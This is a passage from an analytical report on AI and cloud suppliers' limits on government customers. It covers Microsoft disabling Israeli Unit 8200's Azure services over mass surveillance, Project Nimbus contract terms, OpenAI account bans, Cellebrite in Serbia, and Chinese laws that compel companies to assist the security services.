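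Secrecy would make violations hard to discover. Kelly's bill would create a central record, modelled on the reporting systems that make aviation safer, of malfunctions, near misses and targets chosen against a commander's intent. Congress's defence committees would receive classified briefings on the trends twice a year. The bill would also let operators report concerns without fear of reprisal. These measures could reveal unreliable weapons, though probably not to the public.

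Enforcement would fall mainly to the Pentagon. Kelly's bill contains no penalties and gives nobody a right to sue. The director who would certify weapons works for the defence secretary, and Liang reports that the Pentagon had proposed to cut the testing office's budget by two-thirds. Congress can hold hearings or withhold money, but it would usually act after a violation. A developer that runs its own safety stack can sometimes block a forbidden request before the model answers it.

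The fiscal 2026 NDAA requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but a system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year. If a dozen engineers ran a model that reads millions of people's messages, the Pentagon might never have to assess it.

Like the directive, the rules on human judgment are also weak protection against the concentration of power, because a commander who orders an autonomous force to fire on protesters is fully in control of it. A limit that addressed this danger would have to require several people who answer to different authorities to agree before such a force can act inside the country.

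## Microsoft, Google and Amazon in Israel: cutting off a state customer

In September 2025, five months before the US government blacklisted Anthropic, Microsoft disabled some of the services it sold to an Israeli military intelligence unit. Reporters had revealed that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Google and Amazon supply Israel under a contract that reportedly forbids them from cutting off the state like this. Both arrangements mainly cover storage and computing power, not language models, but the companies also sold Israel AI services such as translation.

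### What Unit 8200 kept on Azure

Unit 8200 intercepts communications for the Israeli army, much as the NSA does for the United States. It used to store the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, an August 2025 investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. In late 2021 the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won his support for a separate, customised area within Azure. The unit could then store the calls of millions of Palestinians, whether or not it suspected them. Several Israeli sources said the project's goal was "a million calls an hour".

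The reporters interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian obtained internal Microsoft documents, which suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Dozens of army units bought cloud services from Microsoft, so some of this data may have been unrelated to phone calls. JTA, a Jewish news agency, cited a later Guardian figure of up to 8,000 terabytes for the calls alone. At the same conversion rate, that is about 140 million hours, or about 25 hours for each of the roughly 5.5 million Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza.

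The AI services mattered because nobody could listen to so much audio. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*, the Associated Press had reported in February 2025 that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, then checked the results against its own targeting systems. Unit 8200 had also built a system that rated each Palestinian text message it collected for danger.

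Three intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the unit had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza, and that the archive often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. One officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, the archive was "where they find the excuse". Other sources said it had saved Israeli lives by identifying people who talked about carrying out attacks. Both accounts are plausible, because recordings of a whole population will contain some real plots as well as material that could be used against almost anyone.

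Few of the people in the archive are Israeli citizens, yet the Israeli army can arrest or kill them. A limit like Anthropic's, which protects a country's own population from its government, might not have covered them. Microsoft's broader rule protected civilians in general.

### Why Microsoft's first review found nothing

Microsoft had already investigated once. In May 2025, after employees protested about its work for the Israeli military, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had interviewed dozens of staff, examined documents and hired an outside firm. It said it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. It warned that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

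The recordings were on Microsoft's own servers, so neither of those gaps explains the failure. But Microsoft promised its customers that it would not look at their files in this type of investigation. That promise protects hospitals and newspapers as well as armies, and few organisations would use a cloud without it. Because of it, Microsoft can see that a customer has stored thousands of terabytes of data, but not whether the data contains phone calls.

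Some Microsoft employees probably knew more. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, found that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least". Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in the unit or were still reservists in it, according to Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy*. An intelligence source told +972 that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to learn exactly what the unit was storing. The source thought they could guess, though, because the unit had told them that it had run out of server space and that the files were audio.

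Microsoft told the reporters that it had never been aware of the surveillance. This may be true of senior executives in the United States, and the company says Nadella attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes. It is harder to believe that nobody on the engineering team knew, because according to an internal document the team was in daily contact with the unit. Microsoft also had a commercial reason not to ask too many questions, since it expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

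### What Microsoft cut off and what it kept

Nine days after the August report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct a second review. The lawyers examined Microsoft's own business records, including accounts, emails and internal documents, and did not open the ministry's files either. They found that the ministry had used AI services and Azure storage in the Netherlands, which supported parts of the Guardian's report. These findings are hard to reconcile with the Israeli army's statement to +972 that Microsoft was not helping it to store or process data and had not done so in the past.

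On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled" certain subscriptions belonging to a unit of the ministry, including cloud storage and AI services. He did not name the unit. He wrote that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and that, like any company, it decides what to offer its customers. Anthropic's defenders later made much the same distinction between declining to sell and governing.

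Microsoft invoked a term that banned the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, whether or not the surveillance was legal. The army maintained that it acted in accordance with international law, and under an "any lawful use" contract Microsoft would have had to dispute this before it could object. Because its terms included the ban, Microsoft only had to conclude that the customer had broken them. The ministry could have complained that the ban was not prominent, because Microsoft had summarised the same terms in May without mentioning surveillance. Smith said the company had insisted on the principle for more than two decades.

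Microsoft kept most of its relationship with the ministry. Smith said that the company's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft's final report, released in June 2026, confirms that it still supplies the ministry with software, cloud services and AI, including translation. Hossam Nasr, a former employee who helped organise the protests, told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cut off only "a small subset of services to only one unit". Microsoft would not explain how it would prevent the military from moving the surveillance to one of the military's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions.

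That final report added little about the surveillance itself, and Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. The ministry had a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, but Microsoft did not describe any answer. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* criticised the report for omitting the recent departures from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary and pointed out that nobody had examined what the military's data contained.

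Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, left in May 2026, along with senior staff in its governance department. According to IHRB, a team from headquarters had flown to Israel and found that certain units had operated in ways that might have violated the company's code of ethics. JNS, citing the Israeli business newspaper Globes, reported that global management had limited trust in how local managers dealt with the defence establishment.

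Microsoft is also strengthening its checks before it signs national security contracts, and employees can now report misuse anonymously. It promises clearer guidance on security clearances outside the United States, because employees who hold an Israeli clearance may be unable to tell headquarters what a customer is doing. But Microsoft also says it will obey each country's clearance laws, so some employees will still have to keep that information from headquarters. OpenAI's security-cleared staff could face a similar problem at the Pentagon.

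The dispute continued into December 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft's Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) announced that a coalition of legal groups had sent Microsoft a second warning about its Israeli contracts. The Turkish news site Yakın Doğu Haber, in *Sızdırılan belgeler Microsoft'un İsrail'in gözetleme altyapısındaki rolünü ortaya çıkardı*, also reports a complaint to the Dutch data protection authority alleging that Microsoft's Dutch data centre helped run an app the Israeli army uses to monitor Palestinians in the West Bank.

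### The part journalists and employees played

Protests had not been enough to bring about the cut-off. In May 2025 an engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference, and in July sixty investors holding $80 million in shares asked for a review of how Microsoft oversees customers who misuse its AI. Neither led Microsoft to disable anything. In late August, while the second review was under way, protesters entered Smith's office. Microsoft fired some employees involved in the protests, and police arrested others.

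New, specific evidence was decisive. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that it had sources outside Microsoft with information that the company "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". The reporters had also spoken to people from Microsoft and obtained internal company documents. Insiders who helped the reporters therefore probably achieved more than the protesters, although the protests made the report harder for Microsoft to ignore.

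European law may have given Microsoft a further reason to act. The recordings were in the Netherlands, and IHRB reports that the resulting legal risk under EU law alarmed the company. Israel's Justice Ministry had already warned in 2022 that France and Germany required companies to check their supply chains for human rights abuses, and that courts there might order cloud providers to restrict services to Israel.

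### Project Nimbus

Israel's largest cloud deal, Project Nimbus, already protected it against being cut off. Google and Amazon won the $1.2 billion contract in 2021. It runs for an initial seven years and covers government agencies, security services and military units. In October 2025, +972, Local Call and the Guardian published findings from leaked Finance Ministry documents, including a finalised version of the contract.

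According to the leaked documents, Google and Amazon may not suspend or restrict Israel's use of their services, even if Israel violates their terms of service or the companies change their policies. A company that did so would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. The Finance Ministry's analysis lists only three prohibited uses: breaking Israeli law, infringing copyright, and reselling the technology. Nimbus is therefore in substance an "any lawful use" contract, judged by Israeli law, that also bars the companies from cutting off the customer. The White House later sought a similar result with NSPM-11, which directs US agencies to ensure that suppliers cannot disable systems without the government's approval.

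Israeli officials wanted this clause because they feared that employees or shareholders would press the companies to withdraw, as Google's staff had done over Project Maven. In a memo written some months after the deal, the government noted that the companies had agreed to "subordinate" their own terms to the contract. They reportedly won the contract over Microsoft partly because they were willing to do this.

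The clause makes a cut-off expensive but still possible. Google and Amazon run the servers, so either could suspend a ministry's account and pay the penalties. The amounts are not public, but companies of this size could probably afford them. However, the clause lets executives tell protesters that suspending the service would break a contract. It also makes it harder for them to treat a cut-off as routine enforcement of the rules, as Microsoft did.

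The other unusual term applies when a foreign court or police force orders a company to hand over Israel's data and forbids it to tell Israel. Nimbus requires the company to tell Israel anyway, through a coded payment. Within 24 hours of handing over the data, the company must pay the Israeli government a four-digit sum in shekels that begins with the foreign country's dialling code. The payment would be 1,000 shekels for an American order, because the US code is +1, and 3,900 for an Italian one. If the company decides that even this would violate the order, it must pay 100,000 shekels, about $30,000. Israel would then know that some country has obtained its data, but not which one.

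Several former US prosecutors told the Guardian that such payments could breach a company's duty to keep an order secret, though other experts thought the scheme might comply with the letter of the law. Israeli officials noted that their demands "might collide" with US law. The payments matter for usage restrictions because prosecutors may be able to inspect data that the cloud provider has promised not to read. If Israel learned of a secret inquiry, it could move or delete the evidence before investigators asked for more.

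Google said that implying it had been involved in anything illegal was "false" and that suggesting it would evade its legal obligations was "categorically wrong". It said the terms governing Nimbus had not changed, but would not say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Amazon said it had no processes for circumventing confidentiality obligations on legally binding orders and could not see its customers' workloads. Neither company would say whether it had ever sent a coded payment. Israel's Finance Ministry called the suggestion that it compels companies to break the law "baseless".

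These denials mostly concern the payments. None directly disputes that the contract forbids the companies to suspend Israel's access, and the Finance Ministry confirmed that both companies had accepted "stringent contractual obligations" to protect Israel's vital interests. Google has long maintained that the Israeli ministries using its cloud agree to its terms of service and acceptable use policy. But The Intercept reported in 2024 that an "adjusted" set of policies governs Nimbus. It also quoted a Google lawyer who warned before the deal that the company would have to accept a non-negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government. If the leaked terms are accurate, Google's rules may still formally apply, but the company has given up the usual means of enforcing them.

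### Whether the surveillance stopped or moved

Microsoft acted fifty days after the Guardian's report, by which time Unit 8200 had probably moved the recordings. JTA reported that the unit moved them out of the Netherlands within days of publication, and Ynet's *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* also says that the unit withdrew its data before Microsoft disconnected it. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud. Neither the army nor Amazon commented. Microsoft's final report, citing press coverage, says that the ministry apparently planned to use a competitor.

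An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that the cut-off would do "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the army. An Israeli military correspondent cited by All Israel News had also heard that the unit was prepared and continued its operations. *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security*, an op-ed from the Israel Democracy Institute, argued instead that the decision had already affected signals intelligence. The official had an interest in making the loss look small, while a serious loss would support the op-ed's case that Israel should depend less on foreign companies. The official's claim fits the reported timing better, because a unit that has already moved its files loses little when its old supplier disables its account.

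If the recordings did go to Amazon, the cut-off had the perverse effect of moving them from a company that could refuse to store them to one whose contract reportedly forbids it to refuse. Amazon's public statements give no sign that it is looking into this, and the digital rights group EFF said Amazon had not even acknowledged its request for information about the matter.

A refusal by every cloud company might have delayed the unit's project and made it smaller for a time, though a state with Israel's resources could probably have rebuilt it. Sariel had approached Microsoft because the archive was too large for military servers alone. But one source told +972 that it would have been significantly cheaper for the unit to buy its own servers and processors.

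The cut-off still forced Microsoft to examine its Israeli subsidiary, and it may have made other cloud companies warier of similar work. It also caused Israel some inconvenience and lost Microsoft some business. JNS reported in 2026 that the defence ministry was expected to renew its main Microsoft contracts later that year, though probably on a smaller scale. There is no public evidence that the cut-off reduced the number of Palestinians under surveillance.

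### OpenAI's bans and Cellebrite's withdrawal from Serbia

OpenAI has acted against surveillance work without being prompted by press reports. In February 2025 it reported that it had banned accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for a tool that monitored social media for posts about protests in Western countries. The users described sending reports to Chinese security services. In October 2025 OpenAI reported further bans, including one on a user who had asked for help planning a system to compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records. It thought some of the accounts probably belonged to people connected with Chinese government bodies.

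OpenAI could find these users because it can examine what people type into ChatGPT. It also risked little business by banning them, since it does not offer ChatGPT in China and had no contract with the agencies involved. But the bans only cut off the users' access to ChatGPT. The social media tool appeared to run on Meta's open-weight Llama, which neither OpenAI nor Meta could switch off.

Microsoft's case more closely resembles that of Cellebrite, an Israeli company that sells police forces equipment for unlocking phones and copying their contents. In December 2024 Amnesty International reported that Serbian authorities had used Cellebrite's products to unlock the phones of journalists and activists, and had then installed spyware on some of them. Amnesty based its report on technical traces it found when it examined the phones. After investigating, Cellebrite announced in February 2025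 that it had stopped the customers concerned from using its products.

Publicity alone had not stopped the abuse. Amnesty later found that Serbian authorities had used a Cellebrite product on a student protester's phone on 25 December, nine days after its report. The withdrawal took away a tool that is hard to replace quickly, because unlocking a modern phone depends on security flaws that few companies know about. The withdrawal did not remove the spyware, which Amnesty linked to Serbia's own intelligence service.

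### What a cut-off depends on

| Case | Who discovered the misuse | Supplier's power to act | Effect on the surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Journalists, with sources in Microsoft and Israeli intelligence | Could disable services under its own terms | Probably moved to another supplier |
| Google and Amazon under Nimbus | No public finding by either company | Contract reportedly bars suspension | No known cut-off |
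| OpenAI and accounts linked to China | OpenAI | Could ban accounts | Users lost ChatGPT's help, but other models remained |
| Cellebrite and Serbia | Amnesty International | Could stop customers using its products | Serbian agencies lost one tool, though the spyware remained |

Before a supplier can cut off a customer for breaking its terms, it has to discover the breach. OpenAI could do this itself, but Microsoft and Cellebrite needed outside evidence. Getting that evidence took luck as well as skill, since Amnesty had phones it could examine and the Guardian had people willing to leak documents. On a classified American network, the people under surveillance would probably have nothing to examine, and an employee who leaked could go to prison. Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon does with Claude Gov, so it would have even less chance than Microsoft of discovering a breach.

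The supplier also needs a contract that lets it act on what it learns. Microsoft's standard terms allowed this, but Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that Microsoft was the only one of the three big cloud companies without a special agreement with the Israeli government. Israel had secured more restrictive terms for Google and Amazon before either had any known reason to cut it off. Other governments can demand the same when they next buy cloud or AI services, and Microsoft's decision gives them a reason to.

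Finally, the customer must have limited power to punish the supplier. The partnership with Unit 8200 was worth less than 0.1% of Microsoft's annual revenue, which was about $282 billion in the year to June 2025. Israel could move its business elsewhere, but it could not order Microsoft's other customers to stop dealing with the company, as Hegseth tried to do with Anthropic's customers. Israel also needed Microsoft's software and help with cybersecurity. Serbia had even less influence over Cellebrite.

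Microsoft appears to have been less demanding with the US government. In May 2026 it agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks for "lawful operational use", and the Pentagon announced no restriction on mass surveillance. The comparison is imperfect because the full contract is secret and nobody has published evidence that the Pentagon misused Microsoft's services. But the Pentagon is a far larger customer than Unit 8200, and by then it had shown that it might retaliate against a supplier that refused its terms.

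Human rights groups want Microsoft to go further in Israel. In October 2025 Human Rights Watch (2025) and other organisations published a letter asking it to suspend all business that contributes to grave abuses by Israeli government bodies. EFF joined a similar letter in May 2026, which also asked Microsoft to release its findings. A wider suspension would make it harder for the army to move forbidden work to another Azure subscription. But it would also interrupt services unrelated to surveillance and give Israel more reason to move to suppliers that have promised never to cut it off.

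## China: a legal duty to assist the security services

Israel protected its access to cloud services by getting Google and Amazon to sign a restrictive contract. The Chinese government has less need for such contracts because Chinese law already obliges companies to help the police and the intelligence agencies. Some opponents of usage restrictions conclude that American developers weaken their own side when they refuse a government request, since their Chinese rivals cannot refuse one. Chinese developers do seem unable to refuse their government, but the wording of the laws only partly explains why, and there is little public proof that the developers have actively helped the army.

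### What the laws require

Four laws matter most to an AI developer:

| Law | Who can demand help | What they can demand | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law (2017), Article 14 | State security, police intelligence and military intelligence | "Necessary support, assistance and cooperation" | For obstruction, a warning, up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution |
| Cybersecurity Law (amended 2025), Article 30 | Police and state security | Technical support for national security work and criminal investigations | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan if the company still refuses after an order to comply, or if the case is serious |
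| Data Security Law (2021), Article 35 | Police and state security | Data | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan |
| Counter-Espionage Law (revised 2023) | State security | Evidence, files and data in espionage cases | For withholding evidence of known espionage, up to 10 days' detention and 30,000 yuan |

The best-known Chinese law imposing this duty is the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies invoke that duty in a particular case. Officers with the right documents can enter restricted premises, question staff and take files. They can also commandeer communications equipment and buildings, but must pay for their use.

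Article 8 requires the agencies to act lawfully, respect human rights and protect the legitimate interests of organisations. A company that thinks an agency has overstepped can complain, and the authorities must investigate and report the result. But the law does not require a judge to approve a demand, and it does not let the company delay compliance until its complaint is answered.

The Cybersecurity Law is more specific. It imposes a duty of technical support, which moved from Article 28 to Article 30 when amendments took effect in January 2026. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), an English translation, defines the "network operators" who owe this duty as the owners and managers of networks and the providers of network services. A developer that runs a chatbot clearly qualifies. CSET's translation omits the penalties in Article 70, but City-Yuwa's *ネットワーク安全法*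 (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation, includes them. The penalties include fines of up to 100,000 yuan for responsible managers.

These fines are small, at most about $70,000 for the company, and the article does not let the authorities close the business. A company that fails to remove banned content can be fined twenty times as much and lose its licence. The 2025 amendments raised several of the law's penalties, but according to the text of the decision in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025), they did not change the fine for refusing to help the police.

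Under the Data Security Law, police and state security officers must go through "strict approval procedures" before they obtain data, according to DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). Article 35 does not specify who gives the approval, and the company must cooperate. The law defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form. That plainly includes users' conversations with a chatbot, and it arguably includes a model's parameters, in which case the police could demand a copy of an unpublished model. The law also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without permission. The maximum fine for doing so is 5 million yuan, ten times the maximum for refusing to cooperate with China's own police.

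The revised Counter-Espionage Law mainly widens what counts as spying. It now covers documents, data and other items related to national security interests, a term the law does not define, according to the US counterintelligence centre (NCSC (2023)). State security officers can obtain files and data with approval from the head of an office at city level or above. People who are fined or detained can ask for an administrative review and then go to court. Chinese administrative law generally offers the same route against fines under the other laws, so a company can contest its punishment, but only after it has defied the police.

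If the police in a Chinese city asked a developer to rank residents by political loyalty, they could describe the work as protecting national security, since the Cybersecurity Law lists "inciting subversion of state power" among the activities that endanger it. The developer could argue that the police were exceeding their powers, but it could not rely on its own usage policy, because none of the four laws makes an exception for a supplier's terms. The result resembles an "any lawful use" contract, except that the supplier cannot decline it.

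### The dispute over Article 7

Soon after the National Intelligence Law passed, Tanner's *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017) described its obligations as "ill-defined and open-ended". *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, goes further and treats Article 7 as an announcement that China would compel its citizens and companies to steal secrets from the rest of the world.

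Parts of the text favour a broad reading. The law never defines "organisation". In *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief from the Swedish National China Centre, Carlsson (2025) notes that a May 2017 draft listed companies, political parties and other bodies. She thinks legislators chose the general word to avoid leaving anyone out. By her reading, the law covers foreign companies' branches in China but not their parent companies, and it probably reaches the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese groups. Under the law, the agencies work both at home and abroad, and in practice an agency decides for itself what help is "necessary".

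Jeremy Daum, founder of the website China Law Translate, defends a narrower reading in a 2024 essay, though he thinks the party-state's informal power matters more than the law's wording. The text offers good support for the narrower reading. Articles 7 and 14 both refer to action in accordance with the law, and Article 11 directs the agencies towards threats with some foreign connection. Article 28 punishes people who obstruct intelligence officers but does not mention people who merely decline to help, and no article mentions theft.

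Daum does not argue that Chinese companies are free to refuse. When the revised Counter-Espionage Law took effect, he told AFP that it embodied a "whole-of-society approach" to anything that threatened national security, broadly defined (Hong Kong Free Press, *China's sweeping new anti-espionage law comes into effect*, 2023). Carlsson also thinks that power relations and custom make it hard for companies to resist, regardless of any statute. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* (Government of Canada), published by Canada's intelligence service, likewise says that the intelligence law "codifies existing practice" but also introduced significant new principles.

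The small fines support this view, because a company worth billions of dollars could easily pay 500,000 yuan and keep refusing if it had nothing else to fear. The case of Ant, the financial affiliate of the technology group Alibaba, suggests why companies don't try. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and Tencent had refused to give customers' loan data to a credit agency backed by the central bank. In November 2020, days after Ant's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulators, the authorities halted the company's share sale, which would have been the largest in history at the time. In 2021 Ant's consumer credit service began sending data to the central bank. The regulators had other complaints about Ant, and the security services were not involved. But any developer considering a refusal would know that the state can do far more to it than the Cybersecurity Law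 provides for.

The two readings of Article 7 have nearly the same effect on usage restrictions. Under the narrower one, a developer would have a legal argument against a demand that exceeded an agency's powers, but would have to make it to officials and judges who, like the agency, answer to the Communist Party.

### What the evidence on DeepSeek shows

In June 2025 a senior US State Department official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The official said that the company had supplied technology services to army research institutions and shared information about its users with the state's surveillance apparatus. The official also said that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the army and its suppliers. Reuters could not verify the procurement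 figure, and DeepSeek did not answer its questions.

Later that year, Reuters examined some records itself and found about a dozen army tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. It also described a military vehicle from the state-owned arms maker Norinco that used DeepSeek's technology and could drive itself on combat support missions.

These records are good evidence that the Chinese army wants DeepSeek's models and that its suppliers use them, but not that DeepSeek helped. The models are open-weight, so the army can use them without DeepSeek's knowledge, just as researchers linked to the army built ChatBIT on Meta's Llama.

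Proof that DeepSeek itself had helped might be a contract in the company's name, a version of the model that its engineers had adapted for the army, or a record of user data passing to an agency. The State Department official alleged help of this kind but published no supporting documents. The official may have had secret intelligence, but the US government also had an interest in making the accusation because it was trying to stop DeepSeek from obtaining advanced American chips.

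Accusations against other developers have much the same weakness. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu, a Beijing developer, on an export blacklist for helping to modernise the Chinese military through its AI research. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of helping the Chinese military with operations against American targets. The newspaper could not verify the claims, and Alibaba called them nonsense.

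In a January 2026 letter, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House of Representatives' committee on China, alleged that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently and that the Chinese military later used those models. The letter drew on documents from Nvidia about work done in 2024, so it is better evidence that Nvidia helped DeepSeek than that DeepSeek helped the military. Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as an ordinary commercial customer.

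The distinction matters more for judging what a developer's refusal could achieve than for the Chinese army, which can do a great deal with a downloaded model. Even if DeepSeek's leaders opposed all military work, the army would still have their models. The developer's attitude matters more for models that run only on its own servers, and for chatbots, since only the operator has the users' conversations. In both cases, Chinese law gives the state a right to demand help.

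Chinese security agencies do not depend entirely on Chinese developers either, as the ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI banned for surveillance work suggest.

### Limits that Chinese developers have published

Some Chinese developers published bans on military use. Zhipu's licence for ChatGLM-6B, an open-weight model it released in 2023, forbade military uses and any act that might undermine China's national security. DeepSeek's licence for the first version of its V3 model, released in December 2024, prohibited using the model "for military use in any way", which was stricter on paper than any restriction Anthropic asked the Pentagon to accept.

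DeepSeek dropped the ban almost at once. It released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, an open-source licence that does not restrict how people use the software, and moved V3 to the same licence in March. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models under another open-source licence without a military clause, and Zhipu has also adopted the MIT licence. Developers have an ordinary commercial reason to do this, since businesses prefer familiar licences that their lawyers don't have to study. No public evidence shows that the army asked DeepSeek for the change, and the ban had probably made little difference, because DeepSeek is not known to have enforced it.

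Chinese models refuse many requests, and some of those refusals are compulsory. Rules from 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the government. A technical standard from 2024 told developers to test their models on at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and to reach a refusal rate of at least 95%. The Chinese standard concerns what ordinary citizens can ask, whereas the Pentagon, by OpenAI's account, wanted minimal refusal rates in a model for its own staff. Unlike the limits Anthropic defended, which were meant to protect people from their government, these compulsory refusals protect the state from the public.

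No Chinese AI developer is publicly known to have refused a request from the army, the police or the intelligence agencies, but this is weak evidence that none has, because Article 7 requires companies to keep intelligence work secret. Anyone who leaks such secrets can be detained for up to 15 days or prosecuted. A Chinese executive who turned down an agency probably could not have published a statement about it the way Amodei did in February 2026. Foreigners would be unlikely to hear of any quiet refusals or delays.

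### How American powers compare

The United States can also compel companies to help its intelligence agencies. Under section 702, the government can direct communications providers to supply the "information, facilities, or assistance" it needs to collect foreigners' messages, and providers normally have to keep the order secret. The penalties can be much heavier than China's. When Yahoo resisted orders under an earlier version of this law in 2008, the government threatened to fine it $250,000 a day, and each day's fine would have been more than three times the maximum Chinese fine for refusing technical support.

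Yahoo could object in court before complying, although the court met in secret and ruled against it. The American power is also narrower, because it compels a provider to help collect the messages of particular foreign targets, while the Chinese duty to provide technical support has no such limit. Section 702 might require an American developer to hand over a foreign user's conversations with its chatbot, but it would not require the developer to analyse a city's records for the government or retrain its model.

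The FBI came closer to demanding that kind of work in 2016, when a court ordered Apple to write software that would help investigators unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple publicly refused and contested the order. The government withdrew the case after finding another way into the phone, so no higher court decided whether the government could force a company to create a tool. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic raised a similar question, which also went unresolved.

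Neither the US nor China relies mainly on its formal powers to compel companies. The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic is closer to what Chinese regulators did to Ant than to anything in the Cybersecurity Law. But Anthropic could defend itself in public and in court and still sell its shares, while Ant had to abandon its share sale and restructure under its regulators' supervision.

### Whether Western limits are a handicap

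The argument from competition with China is that if American suppliers can refuse military work and Chinese suppliers can't, the Chinese army will get better tools sooner. The premise about Chinese suppliers is close to true. A few Chinese developers have published limits on use, but no known limit has stopped the Chinese state from doing anything.

Mass domestic surveillance, such as building files on a million Americans, would do little to help the United States defend Taiwan or intercept a missile. It might help find Chinese spies, but Anthropic's terms already allowed lawful counterintelligence. The Chinese state's freedom to watch its own population may make the Communist Party more secure in power, but that is a poor reason for the United States to want the same freedom.

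The argument is stronger for autonomous weapons. A drone that waits for a person's approval may lose to one that doesn't, especially when an enemy is jamming its radio link. If the Chinese army were willing to use drones that attack without approval and American suppliers would not help build them, the United States could be at a real disadvantage. Its size would depend on whether the weapons work. If current models are as unreliable as Amodei thinks, an army gains nothing by rushing out drones that attack the wrong targets. Chinese officers have the same problem. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, found that Chinese defence experts had expressed doubts in their own journals about whether they could trust AI systems in combat.

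The difficult period would come later, when autonomous weapons worked well enough for a government willing to take risks but not for a cautious supplier. Even then, one supplier's refusal would stop the United States only if no other supplier could do the work, and the Pentagon had little trouble finding others after Anthropic refused. A refusal by every leading American developer would be a much more serious handicap, but nothing like that has happened.

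The duty to assist also hurts Chinese companies. Carlsson warns that they lose trust on the world market because foreigners know about the duty, and The Cipher Brief argues that the law backfired because other countries began to examine Chinese companies and citizens more closely. Several governments, including those of Australia and Taiwan, banned DeepSeek from official devices in early 2025. Customers can avoid some of the danger by running an open-weight model on their own computers, which may be one reason Chinese developers publish so many of them.

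American developers sell abroad too, and their foreign customers already have reason to worry about section 702. A developer that can publicly refuse its own government offers those customers something a Chinese rival does not. If Washington made such refusals impossible, American companies would lose one of the few advantages they get from the difference between the two systems.
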